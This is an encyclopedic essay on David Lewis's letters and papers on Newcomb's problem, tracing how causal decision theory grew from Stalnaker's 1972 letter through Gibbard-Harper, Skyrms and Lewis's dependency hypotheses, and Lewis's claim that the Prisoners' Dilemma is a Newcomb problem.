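# David Lewis's letters on Newcomb's problem and decision theory

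## What are these letters, and what problem do they discuss?

David Lewis (1941–2001) was an American philosopher who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 1966 and at Princeton from 1970. He wrote on metaphysics, language, mind, causation and rational choice, and published more than a hundred articles and four books, including *Convention* (1969) and *Counterfactuals* (1973).

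Lewis developed much of this work in letters. Some of them concern decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when unsure what each option will lead to, and in particular Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that divided decision theorists. Evidential decision theorists hold that you should choose the act that would be the best news, while causal decision theorists hold that you should choose the act you expect to cause the best results, ignoring anything the act indicates but does not cause. Lewis was one of the founders of causal decision theory.

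### The correspondence and the 2020 edition

Lewis corresponded professionally from about 1960 until his death. The University of Manchester's *The David Lewis papers* puts the total at about 16,000 pages to and from some 1,000 philosophers, including about 13,000 pages of real philosophical content. He left few letters unanswered and kept copies of nearly all his replies. Often he would write to a friend about a theory that attracted him, base a draft on the letter, and later work the draft into an article.

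Lewis's longest exchange, with the Australian metaphysician D. M. Armstrong, is 690 pages long, and the tenth longest, with Rae Langton, is 130. Richard Jeffrey, Robert Stalnaker and Brian Skyrms, who all did much to shape the debate over Newcomb's problem, are not among the top ten. But page counts are a poor guide to influence. Jeffrey, for example, joined the Princeton faculty in 1974, so he and Lewis could talk in the department instead of writing.

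Lewis's widow, the philosopher Stephanie Lewis, gave his papers to Princeton in 2016. She had also collected some of his letters from the people he sent them to, according to Princeton University Library's guide to the collection, *David Lewis Papers*. The library files both sides of each exchange together. Most of the collection is open to researchers, but the files that the family marked as confidential will stay closed until 2036. When Princeton University Library's *David K. Lewis and Analytical Philosophy* (2016) announced the gift, two research projects were already using the letters. Helen Beebee, then at the University of Manchester, led the project that produced the main published edition.

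Beebee and A. R. J. Fisher edited that edition, *Philosophical Letters of David K. Lewis*, which Oxford University Press published in two volumes in 2020. Volume 1 covers causation, modality (the theory of possibility and necessity) and ontology. Volume 2 covers mind, language and epistemology, and it includes the letters on decision theory. The publisher's description lists "decision theory and rationality" among the topics but doesn't give recipients or dates for those letters.

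In their preface to the second volume, Beebee and Fisher describe the selection as one-sided. They print Lewis's letters, along with portions of letters from seven of his correspondents. They also made cuts, such as omitting the smaller points from a 1977 letter on time travel. The University of Manchester project has posted the full text of that letter.

An edition of only the letters Lewis wrote leaves out some of the letters that matter most to decision theory. One is Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis*, dated 21 May 1972, which proposed a new way of calculating how good an act is. Readers know it from *Ifs*, an anthology on conditionals that printed it in 1981.

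Lewis's own letters are good evidence of when he held a view and how he put it before publication. In May 1973, he told his friend J. J. C. Smart that he was close to finishing a paper on causation, and added, "I've been working on it since 1959!" Readers could not have learned this from the paper itself. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride quote the letter in *An Intellectual Biography of the Young David Lewis*. But Lewis was looking back fourteen years, and his date was slightly wrong. The University of Manchester project found the same theory in an essay he wrote for his first philosophy class, which he took in the autumn of 1958.

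The letters also contain long replies to critics, which Lewis seldom gave in print, according to the University of Manchester's *Philosophical Letters of David K. Lewis*. But readers cannot tell from Lewis's half of an exchange who thought of something first. If he thanks a correspondent for an idea, they don't see how the correspondent put it, and if he seems to have written nothing on a subject for some years, the editors may have chosen other letters. Both limits matter for causal decision theory because several people worked out versions of it during the 1970s. Much of that history has to come from the published papers, which are complete and dated.

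### Newcomb's problem

Lewis had some preparation for puzzles about choice. In the early 1960s he wrote technical papers on game theory for the Hudson Institute, a think tank that studied nuclear strategy. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks you to imagine a being, perhaps from a scientifically advanced planet. You have enormous confidence in its power to predict your choices. It has often predicted your choices and other people's correctly, and as far as you know it has never been wrong about you.

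You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you choose, the being predicts what you will do. It puts the million in the closed box if it predicts you will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts you will take both. You know all of this, and you also know that the being can't change what is in the boxes by the time you choose.

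There are four possible results:

| | The closed box holds a million | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to ask how well you can expect to do on the supposition that you perform each act. Write P(O given A) for your credence, or degree of belief, in an outcome O on the supposition that you do A. The evidential expected value of an act is then

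V(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O given A) × V(O).

You take each outcome that might follow, multiply its value by how likely you think it is given the act, and add up the results. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that a dollar is always worth the same to you. Then:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

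By this measure, one-boxing is ninety times better than two-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000r dollars and two-boxing has one of 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r dollars. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

The case for two-boxing doesn't depend on probabilities. If the million is in the closed box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the closed box gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking only the closed box gets you nothing. Either way, you end up $1,000 richer by taking both. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in every column of the table. A friend who could see into the closed box would hope that you take both, whatever she saw there.

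Dominance arguments can go wrong, however. A student might reason that whether she passes or fails tomorrow's exam, she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema, so she shouldn't study. This is a mistake because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. A dominance argument is safe only if the states at the head of the columns do not depend on the choice.

Newcomb's problem meets that condition in one sense of "depend" but not in another. The contents of the closed box depend heavily on your choice in the probabilistic sense, because your credence that the million is there should be 99% if you suppose that you take one box and 1% if you suppose that you take both. They do not depend causally on your choice, since nothing you do now can move money into or out of the box. A one-boxer can therefore say that the dominance argument fails here for the same reason as the student's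 does. A two-boxer will answer that the cases differ, because how the student spends her evening affects her exam result, while your choice has no effect on what is in the box.

The same disagreement arises if the table's columns are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates the other. The two-boxer's argument therefore seems to depend on how the columns are labeled. But the two-boxer has a principled reason to reject the new table. Once the being has made its prediction, your choice affects whether that prediction is right, so these columns fail the causal test that the original ones pass.

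### The trouble for Jeffrey's theory

The formula for V comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Newcomb's problem was awkward for Jeffrey because his formula had been such an improvement on the previous leading theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's theory, the agent weighs the results of an act by her plain credence in each state of the world, using the same credences for every act. This works when the states do not depend on what she does, but the student's chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Suppose passing is worth 100 to her and an evening's study is worth −10. If she applies a single credence of passing, p, to both options, studying comes out at 100p − 10 and going to the cinema at 100p, so by this calculation she should never study, whatever the value of p.

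Savage's approach could avoid this result if the agent first found a set of states that her acts do not influence. Jeffrey removed the need to look for such states by letting the weights vary with the act. If the student thinks that she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, studying is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 and the cinema is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey originally aimed to handle, without causal notions, cases in which states are not independent of acts. Many philosophers at the time regarded causation as obscure, so a theory of rational choice that could do without it was appealing.

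Jeffrey did this by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, things that can be true or false and in which an agent can have some credence. V then applies to every proposition and measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. An act is a proposition the agent can make true, and she should make true the one she would be gladdest to learn. The way she draws up her table therefore no longer matters. Both tables for Newcomb's problem, the one about the contents of the box and the one about the accuracy of the prediction, give $990,000 and $11,000.

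The weakness is that conditional credences do not distinguish between two reasons your credence in a state can go up on the supposition of an act: the act would help to produce the state, or it would be a sign that the state already obtains. This is harmless for the student, since studying is good news about the exam precisely because it helps her to pass. In Newcomb's problem, however, taking one box is excellent evidence that you are about to be rich but does nothing to make you rich. Joyce, in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, describes Jeffrey's agents as choosing with an eye to securing *evidence* that good results will follow, and such an agent forgoes the thousand dollars.

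Whether this refutes Jeffrey's theory depends on which choice is right. Convinced one-boxers will think the theory gets a hard case right, while two-boxers will think it gets the case wrong. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, takes the two-boxer's view that dominance gives the rational answer. It concludes that the problem is a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory, though it grants that the theory has many merits. Jeffrey himself came to think that his original theory needed repair.

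A two-boxer who wants to replace the theory needs a way to say what an act would bring about. The usual tool is the *counterfactual*, a conditional about what would happen if something were so. In *Counterfactuals*, Lewis proposed, roughly, that "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds where A is true and which are otherwise most like the actual world.

Suppose that the million is in the closed box and that you are about to take that box alone. The counterfactual "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is then true, because in the most similar world where you take both, the million is still there. Yet your credence that you will get $1,001,000, given that you take both, is only 1%. You can also read the conditional by reasoning backwards: if you took both, the being would have foreseen it, and the box would be empty. Two-boxers set this reading aside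 when they deliberate, because they hold that a choice made now has no influence over an earlier prediction.

Nearly all versions of causal decision theory rest on counterfactuals understood in the first way. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow counts Skyrms as the only exception, though even Skyrms accepts a counterfactual restatement of his view.

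## How did Lewis and his correspondents arrive at causal decision theory?

### Stalnaker's letter of 1972

Robert Stalnaker had only just come across Newcomb's problem when he wrote to Lewis on 21 May 1972. The printed letter is less than two pages long, but causal decision theory grew out of the formula in it. Let S1 to Sn be the possible outcomes of an act A, described so that exactly one of them must come about, and write "A > S" for the counterfactual "if A were done, S would hold". Stalnaker proposed that the expected utility of the act is

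u(A) = P(A > S1) × u(S1) + ... + P(A > Sn) × u(Sn).

Jeffrey had weighted each outcome by its probability given the act. Stalnaker instead weighted it by the probability of the counterfactual that the outcome would occur if the agent performed the act, because an agent who is deliberating compares what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did another. An outcome can be probable given an act merely because the act is a sign of it. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count this as a reason to act, since the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that she was not changing the facts.

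His first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that, barring backwards causation, the only rational choice is the dominant one, taking both boxes. That seemed to conflict with the principle of maximizing expected utility, but the new formula removes the conflict. Because your choice has no effect on the prediction, "if I took one box, the million would be there" is exactly as probable as "if I took both boxes, the million would be there". The formula therefore gives the million the same weight in both cases, and the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher.

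Stalnaker kept conditional probability for revising beliefs. He pointed out that once you have taken both boxes, you should bet that you will not get the million, and that if you had taken one box, you should have bet that you would. He did not think this gave you any reason for regret, because a different choice would have changed only the fair betting odds.

The letter ends with a harder case, in which an act may be both a sign of an outcome and a cause of it. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely: that smoking causes cancer, or that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. He can't tell whether he has that temperament. Stalnaker gives no figures, but invented ones show how his formula works. Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, and that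 the man thinks himself as likely to smoke as not. If smoking is the cause, his risk would be 30% if he smoked and 10% if he didn't. If the genetic explanation is right, his risk is 20% whatever he does. Averaging over the two explanations gives him a credence of 25% that he would get cancer if he smoked, and 15% that he would if he didn't.

That difference of 10 points is half the difference between the conditional probabilities, 30% and 10%, so which probabilities he uses can change his decision. Say cancer is worth −100 to him and the pleasure of smoking is worth 15. If he uses the conditional probabilities, the higher chance of cancer reduces the expected value of smoking by 20, which is more than the 15 he gains, so he should abstain. If he uses the probabilities of the counterfactuals, the reduction is only 10, so he should smoke.

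### Probabilities of conditionals

The formula rests on the letter's opening remark that your credences in "if A were done, S would hold" for the various S form a probability distribution, except in the absurd case where A is impossible. They can therefore serve as weights in an expected utility.

The remark bears on a larger question that both men worked on, namely how the probability of a conditional relates to conditional probability. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, had tried to connect the meaning of conditionals with the theory of conditional probability. The simplest connection would be that the probability of "if A, then C" equals the probability of C given A. If the counterfactuals in the letter obeyed that equation, Stalnaker's formula would be Jeffrey's in another notation, and it would favor one-boxing.

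In 1976 Lewis published a proof that no conditional obeys the equation across the board, which means, as he put it in his sequel, *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, for every probability function and every antecedent and consequent. The basic argument is short. Suppose that the equation always holds, and that A leaves it open whether C is true. If you learned C, your probability for C given A would be 1, so your credence in "if A, then C" would have to be 1 too. If you learned that C was false, both would be 0. Your present credence in the conditional is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely you think C is:

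P(if A, then C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).

But the equation also makes this credence equal to P(C given A). So P(C given A) = P(C), and A is no evidence about C. Since some things are evidence about others, the equation fails.

In the same 1976 paper Lewis worked out what the probability of Stalnaker's conditional does measure. Your credence is divided among possible worlds. To find a probability given A, you discard the worlds where A is false and scale up the rest in proportion. To find the probability of a Stalnaker conditional with antecedent A, you move the credence of each world where A is false to the most similar world where A is true, which Lewis called *imaging*. In Newcomb's problem, imaging on two-boxing moves the credence you gave to "I take one box and the million is there" to "I take both boxes and the million is there", and none of it moves to worlds where the million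 is missing.

Lewis's proof shows that the two ways of weighting outcomes must differ in some cases. It does not show which one an agent should use, so it does not settle what to do in Newcomb's problem.

### Gibbard and Harper, and a bet on a coin

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought Stalnaker's proposal to other philosophers in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which they circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and published in 1978. They started from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Their two kinds of expected utility are V, Jeffrey's measure of how welcome the news of an act would be, and U, which uses the probabilities of counterfactuals to measure how well the act serves the agent's goals. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia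 of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they also distinguished causal from evidential decision theory.

Their formula works only if, for each act, some particular outcome is the one that would follow. Gallow gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails, so you should obviously refuse. But suppose that nothing settles how the coin would land. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if I took the bet, the coin would land heads" is true only if it lands heads in all the most similar worlds where you bet. It lands heads in some of them and tails in others, so the counterfactual is false, and so is the one about tails. You know this, so you give each of them a credence of zero:

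U(taking the bet) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0.

Refusing is also worth $0, so the bet is permissible under the formula. The weights add up to 0, when they should add up to 1.

Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals seems to handle the bet better, because it implies that one of the two counterfactuals must be true. If you are equally confident of each, the bet is worth −$99.50, as it should be. But Stalnaker later allowed that it can be indeterminate which of the two is true. Gallow points out that defending the formula then requires the stronger assumption that there is always a definite outcome that would have followed. Gibbard and Harper adopted an assumption of this kind to illustrate their main ideas, but Lewis could not accept it.

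### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

In 1977 Lewis wrote "Gibbard-Harper Decision Theory with Chancy Outcomes", which Philosophie.ch's *David Lewis* lists as an unpublished manuscript. Judging by the title, he was trying to extend the theory to cases like the coin, but the title doesn't show whether he already had the solution he published four years later. Armendt dates the four main versions of causal decision theory to 1976 (Gibbard and Harper), 1978 (Sobel), 1979 (Skyrms) and 1981 (Lewis). Lewis's version is the last of these, but he was working on the subject before the dates Armendt gives for Sobel's and Skyrms's.

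His solution appeared in *Causal decision theory* (1981). Lewis called the noncausal theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", but he held that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. His own theory uses what he called *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the agent's present acts would, or would not, causally affect everything that matters to her. Exactly one of them is true, and she divides her credence among them. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, the expected utility of an act is

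U(A) = sum over dependency hypotheses K of P(K) × V(A and K).

V is again Jeffrey's measure, and his own value for the act takes nearly the same form:

V(A) = sum over dependency hypotheses K of P(K given A) × V(A and K).

The two formulas differ only in the weights. Jeffrey's agent treats her act as evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, and Lewis's agent does not, because she can't influence which one is true. Once a hypothesis is fixed, Lewis can safely use V, since the hypothesis already specifies what the agent's acts would and would not affect. Here he returned to Savage's method of weighting states by plain credences, and required that the agent be unable to influence the states.

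Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. The first is that the closed box holds the million whatever you do, and the second is that it is empty whatever you do. Let p be your credence in the first.

| | The million is there whatever you do (credence p) | The box is empty whatever you do (credence 1 − p) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000p |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

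Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. The predictor's reliability does not change this, because it affects P(K given A), which Lewis's formula does not use.

The coin needs one more step. Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what outcome would follow from an act, but he accepted that there is a fact about what the *chances* would be, where chance is objective probability rather than degree of belief. He therefore built dependency hypotheses from counterfactuals about chances, one for each available act. For the coin, you can be practically certain of a single hypothesis: if you took the bet, there would be a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100, and if you refused, you would lose nothing. Your credences should follow the known chances, so

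U(taking the bet) = 1 × (0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100)) = −$99.50,

and you should refuse. If you had a 10% credence that the coin had two heads, there would be a second hypothesis, on which you would be sure to lose $99. The bet would then be worth 0.9 × (−$99.50) + 0.1 × (−$99) = −$99.45.

Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's when a definite outcome would follow from each act. In that case, each dependency hypothesis assigns one outcome to each act. Your credence that outcome O would follow if you did A is the sum of your credences in all the hypotheses on which A leads to O. Summing over hypotheses therefore gives the same total as summing over outcomes.

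The formula requires that every act be compatible with every dependency hypothesis. V(A and K) is an average over the worlds where A and K are both true, so if an agent gives "A and K" no credence, there is nothing to average. An agent who was absolutely certain that Newcomb's predictor was right would have this problem, because she would rule out taking both boxes and finding the million. Lewis replied that a rational agent is never that certain. Her credence in the combination may be tiny, but that is enough to define the value.

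### Skyrms's version, and how far the theories agree

Brian Skyrms also weighted the value of an act by plain credences in things the agent can't influence, but he described those things differently. His hypotheses specify the factors outside the agent's influence at the time of decision that are causally relevant to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula, where C stands for the factors that the agent may influence:

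U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over C of P(C given K and A) × u(C and K and A)].

The part in square brackets is an expanded form of Lewis's V(A and K). In Newcomb's problem, Skyrms's K is "the million is in the box", while Lewis's K is a pattern of dependence, "the million would be there whichever I chose". Skyrms wanted to use as few unanalyzed counterfactuals as possible because he found them ambiguous. He preferred to start with causal factors and chances and use them to explain the counterfactuals.

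One description may divide the possibilities more finely than the other, but Gallow proves that this need not affect the result. Suppose Skyrms splits one of Lewis's hypotheses in two by a detail that makes no difference to the chances. Given the act, both halves have the same value, so weighting them separately and adding gives the same total as weighting the undivided hypothesis. The proof assumes that each hypothesis, together with an act, fixes the chances of all outcomes, and that the agent's credences follow those chances.

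Lewis wanted to show that the causal theorists agreed on the main points. In his abstract he suggested that their versions "have more in common than meets the eye", and in the paper he treated their disputes about the nature of dependency hypotheses as minor compared with their shared rule for maximizing utility. The openly available accounts of his correspondence don't include what he wrote to Gibbard or Skyrms on these points, so the comparison here relies on the published papers.

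Armendt thinks the versions are very much alike in spirit but finds their differences philosophically significant. Lewis's text gives some support to this view. He distinguished a main thesis, that you should maximize utility calculated from dependency hypotheses, from a subsidiary thesis, that dependency hypotheses are exactly the sets of counterfactuals about chances. He held the subsidiary thesis much more tentatively, accepting it "not without misgivings". His claim of unity is therefore strongest for the main thesis, which Skyrms shared, and weaker for the analysis of dependency hypotheses.

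### Causation or counterfactuals?

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that philosophers have conflated causal decision theory with a different and better theory, which evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if you performed it. His preferred formula is the one in Stalnaker's letter. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory already held Hedden's view. They disagree about three kinds of cases.

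In the first case, you want a window broken, and someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you make the effort to throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself. Your throw would cause the result you want, but you obviously shouldn't bother, because the window will break anyway. Hedden concludes that causing good results is the wrong aim. Gallow answers that the theory depends on *influence*, meaning whether what happens varies with what you do, and never depended on causing in Hedden's sense. Here you have no influence over whether the window breaks.

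Lewis's wording partly supports each of them. He opens his paper with what the agent believes "will most tend to cause good results", which fits Hedden's target. But when Lewis criticizes evidential theory, he objects to seeking good news about matters outside your control, and his formula matches that objection. All the standard versions of causal decision theory imply that you shouldn't throw.

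The second case concerns acts that you value for themselves. You would enjoy a walk before dinner, and you would also like cake, but the walk doesn't affect what is for dessert. A walk does not cause itself, so Hedden suggests that a causal theory will ignore its value. But Lewis's formula uses the value of the act and the dependency hypothesis together. In Gallow's example, the walk and the cake are worth 2 each, and you think there is a 50% chance of cake. Walking is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

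The third case is more difficult. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you will take bet A. You are all but certain that the laws are deterministic, and you must choose between two bets:

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

If you take bet A, Q is almost certainly true and you win $1, but if you take bet B, Q is false and you lose $1. Hedden thinks you should take A, but that a causal theorist must prefer B, because B pays more in both columns and you control neither the initial state nor the laws. Gallow points out that you can't win bet B, since you can't take B when the laws and the initial state entail that you take A. Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every act, so Q is not one, and the argument from the two columns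 fails.

Lewis's actual answer depends on how he read counterfactuals. He held that if you had acted otherwise, the distant past would have been the same and a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred just before your choice. Gallow calculates that, on this reading, bet A is worth 11 × P(A) − 10 dollars, where P(A) is your credence that you will take it, and bet B is worth −$1. So you should take A if that credence is above 9/11 and B if it is below. Some readers will find it odd that the right choice depends on what you predict you will choose. But Stalnaker's formula gives the same result on the same reading, so the oddity is no reason to prefer Hedden's theory to Lewis's.

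Gallow's case is convincing as an account of how Lewis's theory works, since Lewis did spell out dependency hypotheses in counterfactual terms. But Lewis stated his main thesis in terms of causal dependence. Gallow explains that he wanted people who analyzed causal influence differently, as Skyrms did, to be able to accept it too.

Hedden and Lewis do disagree about chances. Lewis assumed, with misgivings, that there is always a fact about what the chances would have been. Hedden is inclined to think that there is always a fact about what would have happened, but if there isn't, he doubts Lewis's assumption. James Joyce had raised the same doubt in 1999. He thought, for example, that if you had had one more child than you ever actually have, there is no fact about what her chance of becoming a dentist would have been.

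## Why did Lewis take both boxes, and why did he think the Prisoners' Dilemma is the same problem?

Under Lewis's formula, you should take both boxes however good the predictor is. He defended that verdict in two short papers, one given as a talk in November 1978 and the other published in spring 1979. The talk addressed a common taunt against two-boxers, that one-boxers end up richer. The 1979 paper answered the more dismissive objection that nobody will ever meet such a predictor, so we can learn nothing about rational choice from intuitions about the case. Lewis replied that people face Newcomb's problem all the time, because the Prisoners' Dilemma is an instance of it.

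### From the predictor to the other prisoner

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. In the usual story the police hold two suspects apart, and each can inform on the other. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, retold the story with Newcomb's sums of money. You and another prisoner each see a transparent box with $1,000 in it, which you may take or leave. Lewis called taking it "ratting". If you leave it, you get nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner gets a million dollars. Your payoffs are:

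| | The other prisoner leaves the thousand | The other prisoner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| You leave your thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take your thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the figures from Newcomb's problem. The other prisoner faces the same table with the roles reversed, so Lewis described the game as two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem share more than their figures. In both, you are offered a thousand, and you may also get a million that nothing you do now can affect. Only the condition for getting the million differs. It depends on another person's choice in the Prisoners' Dilemma and on a prediction of your own choice in Newcomb's problem. To show that this difference is superficial, Lewis changed Newcomb's condition in small steps until it became the prisoners' condition.

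Lewis first argued that a prediction doesn't have to come before the event, since scientists credit new theories with predicting facts that were already known. An early prediction makes it easy to see that your choice can't affect the million, but a simultaneous or later prediction would work just as well, as long as your choice didn't affect it.

No one has to make a prediction, either. A computer could run a process that would justify one, then send a pulse of current to a machine that pays out the million. Your decision would be the same whether or not anyone drew a conclusion about you from the result. Your million only has to depend on some process whose outcome *could* warrant a prediction that you will leave the thousand.

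The best process of this kind is simulation. Someone makes a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and sees what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It can be a poor copy, as long as its choice is some guide to yours. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner. You then get your million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand, which is the condition in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

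### How good must the replica be?

The last step works only if a very imperfect replica will do. Let a be your credence that the other prisoner takes the thousand given that you take yours, and let b be your credence that the other prisoner leaves it given that you leave yours. If value is proportional to money, evidential theory gives

V(leaving) = 1,000,000b

V(taking) = 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000.

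Leaving the thousand has the higher value when a + b is greater than 1.001, which means that the average of a and b is greater than 0.5005. Lewis called this average the average estimated reliability of the process. The threshold is the same for Newcomb's predictor. His general formula for it is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

Because only the average counts, a and b can be far apart. Suppose you think the other prisoner nearly always rats, so that a is 0.95 and b is only 0.10. The average is 0.525. Leaving the thousand has an expected value of $100,000 and taking it $51,000, so by evidential theory you should leave it, even though you would have a 90% chance of getting nothing.

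Lewis concluded that the debates over Newcomb's problem and the Prisoners' Dilemma are the same debate. One-boxers point out that people who leave the thousand probably get the million. Some writers on the Prisoners' Dilemma argue that like-minded partners should cooperate because people who don't rat are probably not ratted on. Lewis rejected both arguments for the same reason. He thought you should rat even if you were certain that the other prisoner would decide as you do, because ratting doesn't affect the other prisoner's choice and gets you another thousand.

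### Are they the same problem?

Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that not every Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Some prisoners know that they are quite unlike each other, and some expect each other to choose at random. The average of a and b is then about 0.5, so both theories recommend ratting. The theories can also agree when the smaller prize is relatively large. If it is worth half as much as the larger one, they disagree only if the average exceeds 0.75.

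Lewis had granted this in a footnote. He thought such games could still count as versions of Newcomb's problem, but agreed that conceptions of rationality don't clash in them. That weakens his claim about everyday life, because although Prisoners' Dilemmas are common, the theories disagree only about those in which people treat their own choices as evidence of what others will choose.

Other critics rejected the equivalence altogether. José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that Lewis's argument fails. In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006), Woodward denies that the game is even two Newcomb problems side by side. One reason for doubt is that describing the game as a Newcomb problem seems to conflict with describing it as a Prisoners' Dilemma. The surer you are that the other prisoner will choose as you do, the less you need to consider the outcomes in which you choose differently.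 If you ignore those outcomes, you are only comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000, and you no longer face a dilemma.

Lewis's low threshold offers an answer to this objection. If a and b are both 60%, the outcomes in which the prisoners differ still get 40% of your credence, yet the evidential calculation already favors leaving the thousand by $199,000. A nearly perfect predictor also makes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem very improbable, so if the objection succeeds, it threatens Newcomb's problem too.

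A second doubt is that the other prisoner has something at stake and may be reasoning about you, while the predictor has no interest in the result. This difference matters to a theory of how two players reason about each other, but it affects your decision only through your credences about what the other prisoner will do. Lewis's claim was about the decision each prisoner faces.

With Lewis's payoffs, ratting gains you exactly $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. In many Prisoners' Dilemmas the gain from defecting depends on the other player's choice, so the table doesn't match Newcomb's exactly. But the same disagreement arises, because defecting still dominates and cooperating is still better news if the players are similar enough. Lewis was therefore right about a large class of Prisoners' Dilemmas, though his title makes a broader claim.

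### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask why two-boxers, if they are so smart, go home with thousands while one-boxers go home with millions. Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) from this taunt. He replied that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because their closed boxes were empty when they chose. They are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already drawn the same moral, that someone who predicts behavior well and richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

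Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral. They would have to if a predictor could do to them what Newcomb's predictor does to two-boxers. So he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million if and only if he expects the subject to make the choice that evidential theory condemns, whichever that is. If the theory condemns neither choice, he will never leave a million. The subject is convinced, or nearly convinced, that the prediction is correct.

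Lewis proved that this story contradicts itself. Suppose evidential theory advises against one-boxing. The predictor then leaves the million for one-boxers, which makes one-boxing excellent news, so the theory recommends it. If the theory advises against two-boxing, the million goes to two-boxers, so the theory recommends two-boxing. If the choices are tied, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the choices are not tied. But a predictor can reward violations of causal theory without contradiction, because that theory still recommends two-boxing after the reward is announced.

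One-boxers can therefore consistently hold that a rational choice never foreseeably leaves people poorer, and two-boxers can consistently deny it. Lewis regretted this result and called it a standoff. It fits his view of philosophy more generally. According to the University of Manchester's *Letter of the month*, he wrote to a correspondent named Solomon that philosophical disagreements often reach a deadlock.

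Someone suggested to Lewis that the imagined problem was possible after all. A subject might be sure that he would do whatever evidential theory recommends, infer that there was no million for him, and take both boxes for the thousand. Lewis answered that a person who is sure what he will do has stopped deliberating. Anyone still deliberating must be uncertain about his credences, his utilities or the standard of rationality he will follow.

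Later writers have asked whether the taunt compares people who had the same opportunities. Two-boxers compare only people whose closed boxes held the same amount, and among those, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, describes a reply by the collection's editor, Arif Ahmed. Ahmed counts an outcome as an opportunity if the agent's confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. By that test, everyone facing a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, and the one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer objects that you could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking hard work would make them rich. This is a serious problem for Ahmed's test, because someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 plainly has better prospects than someone choosing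 between nothing and $1,000.

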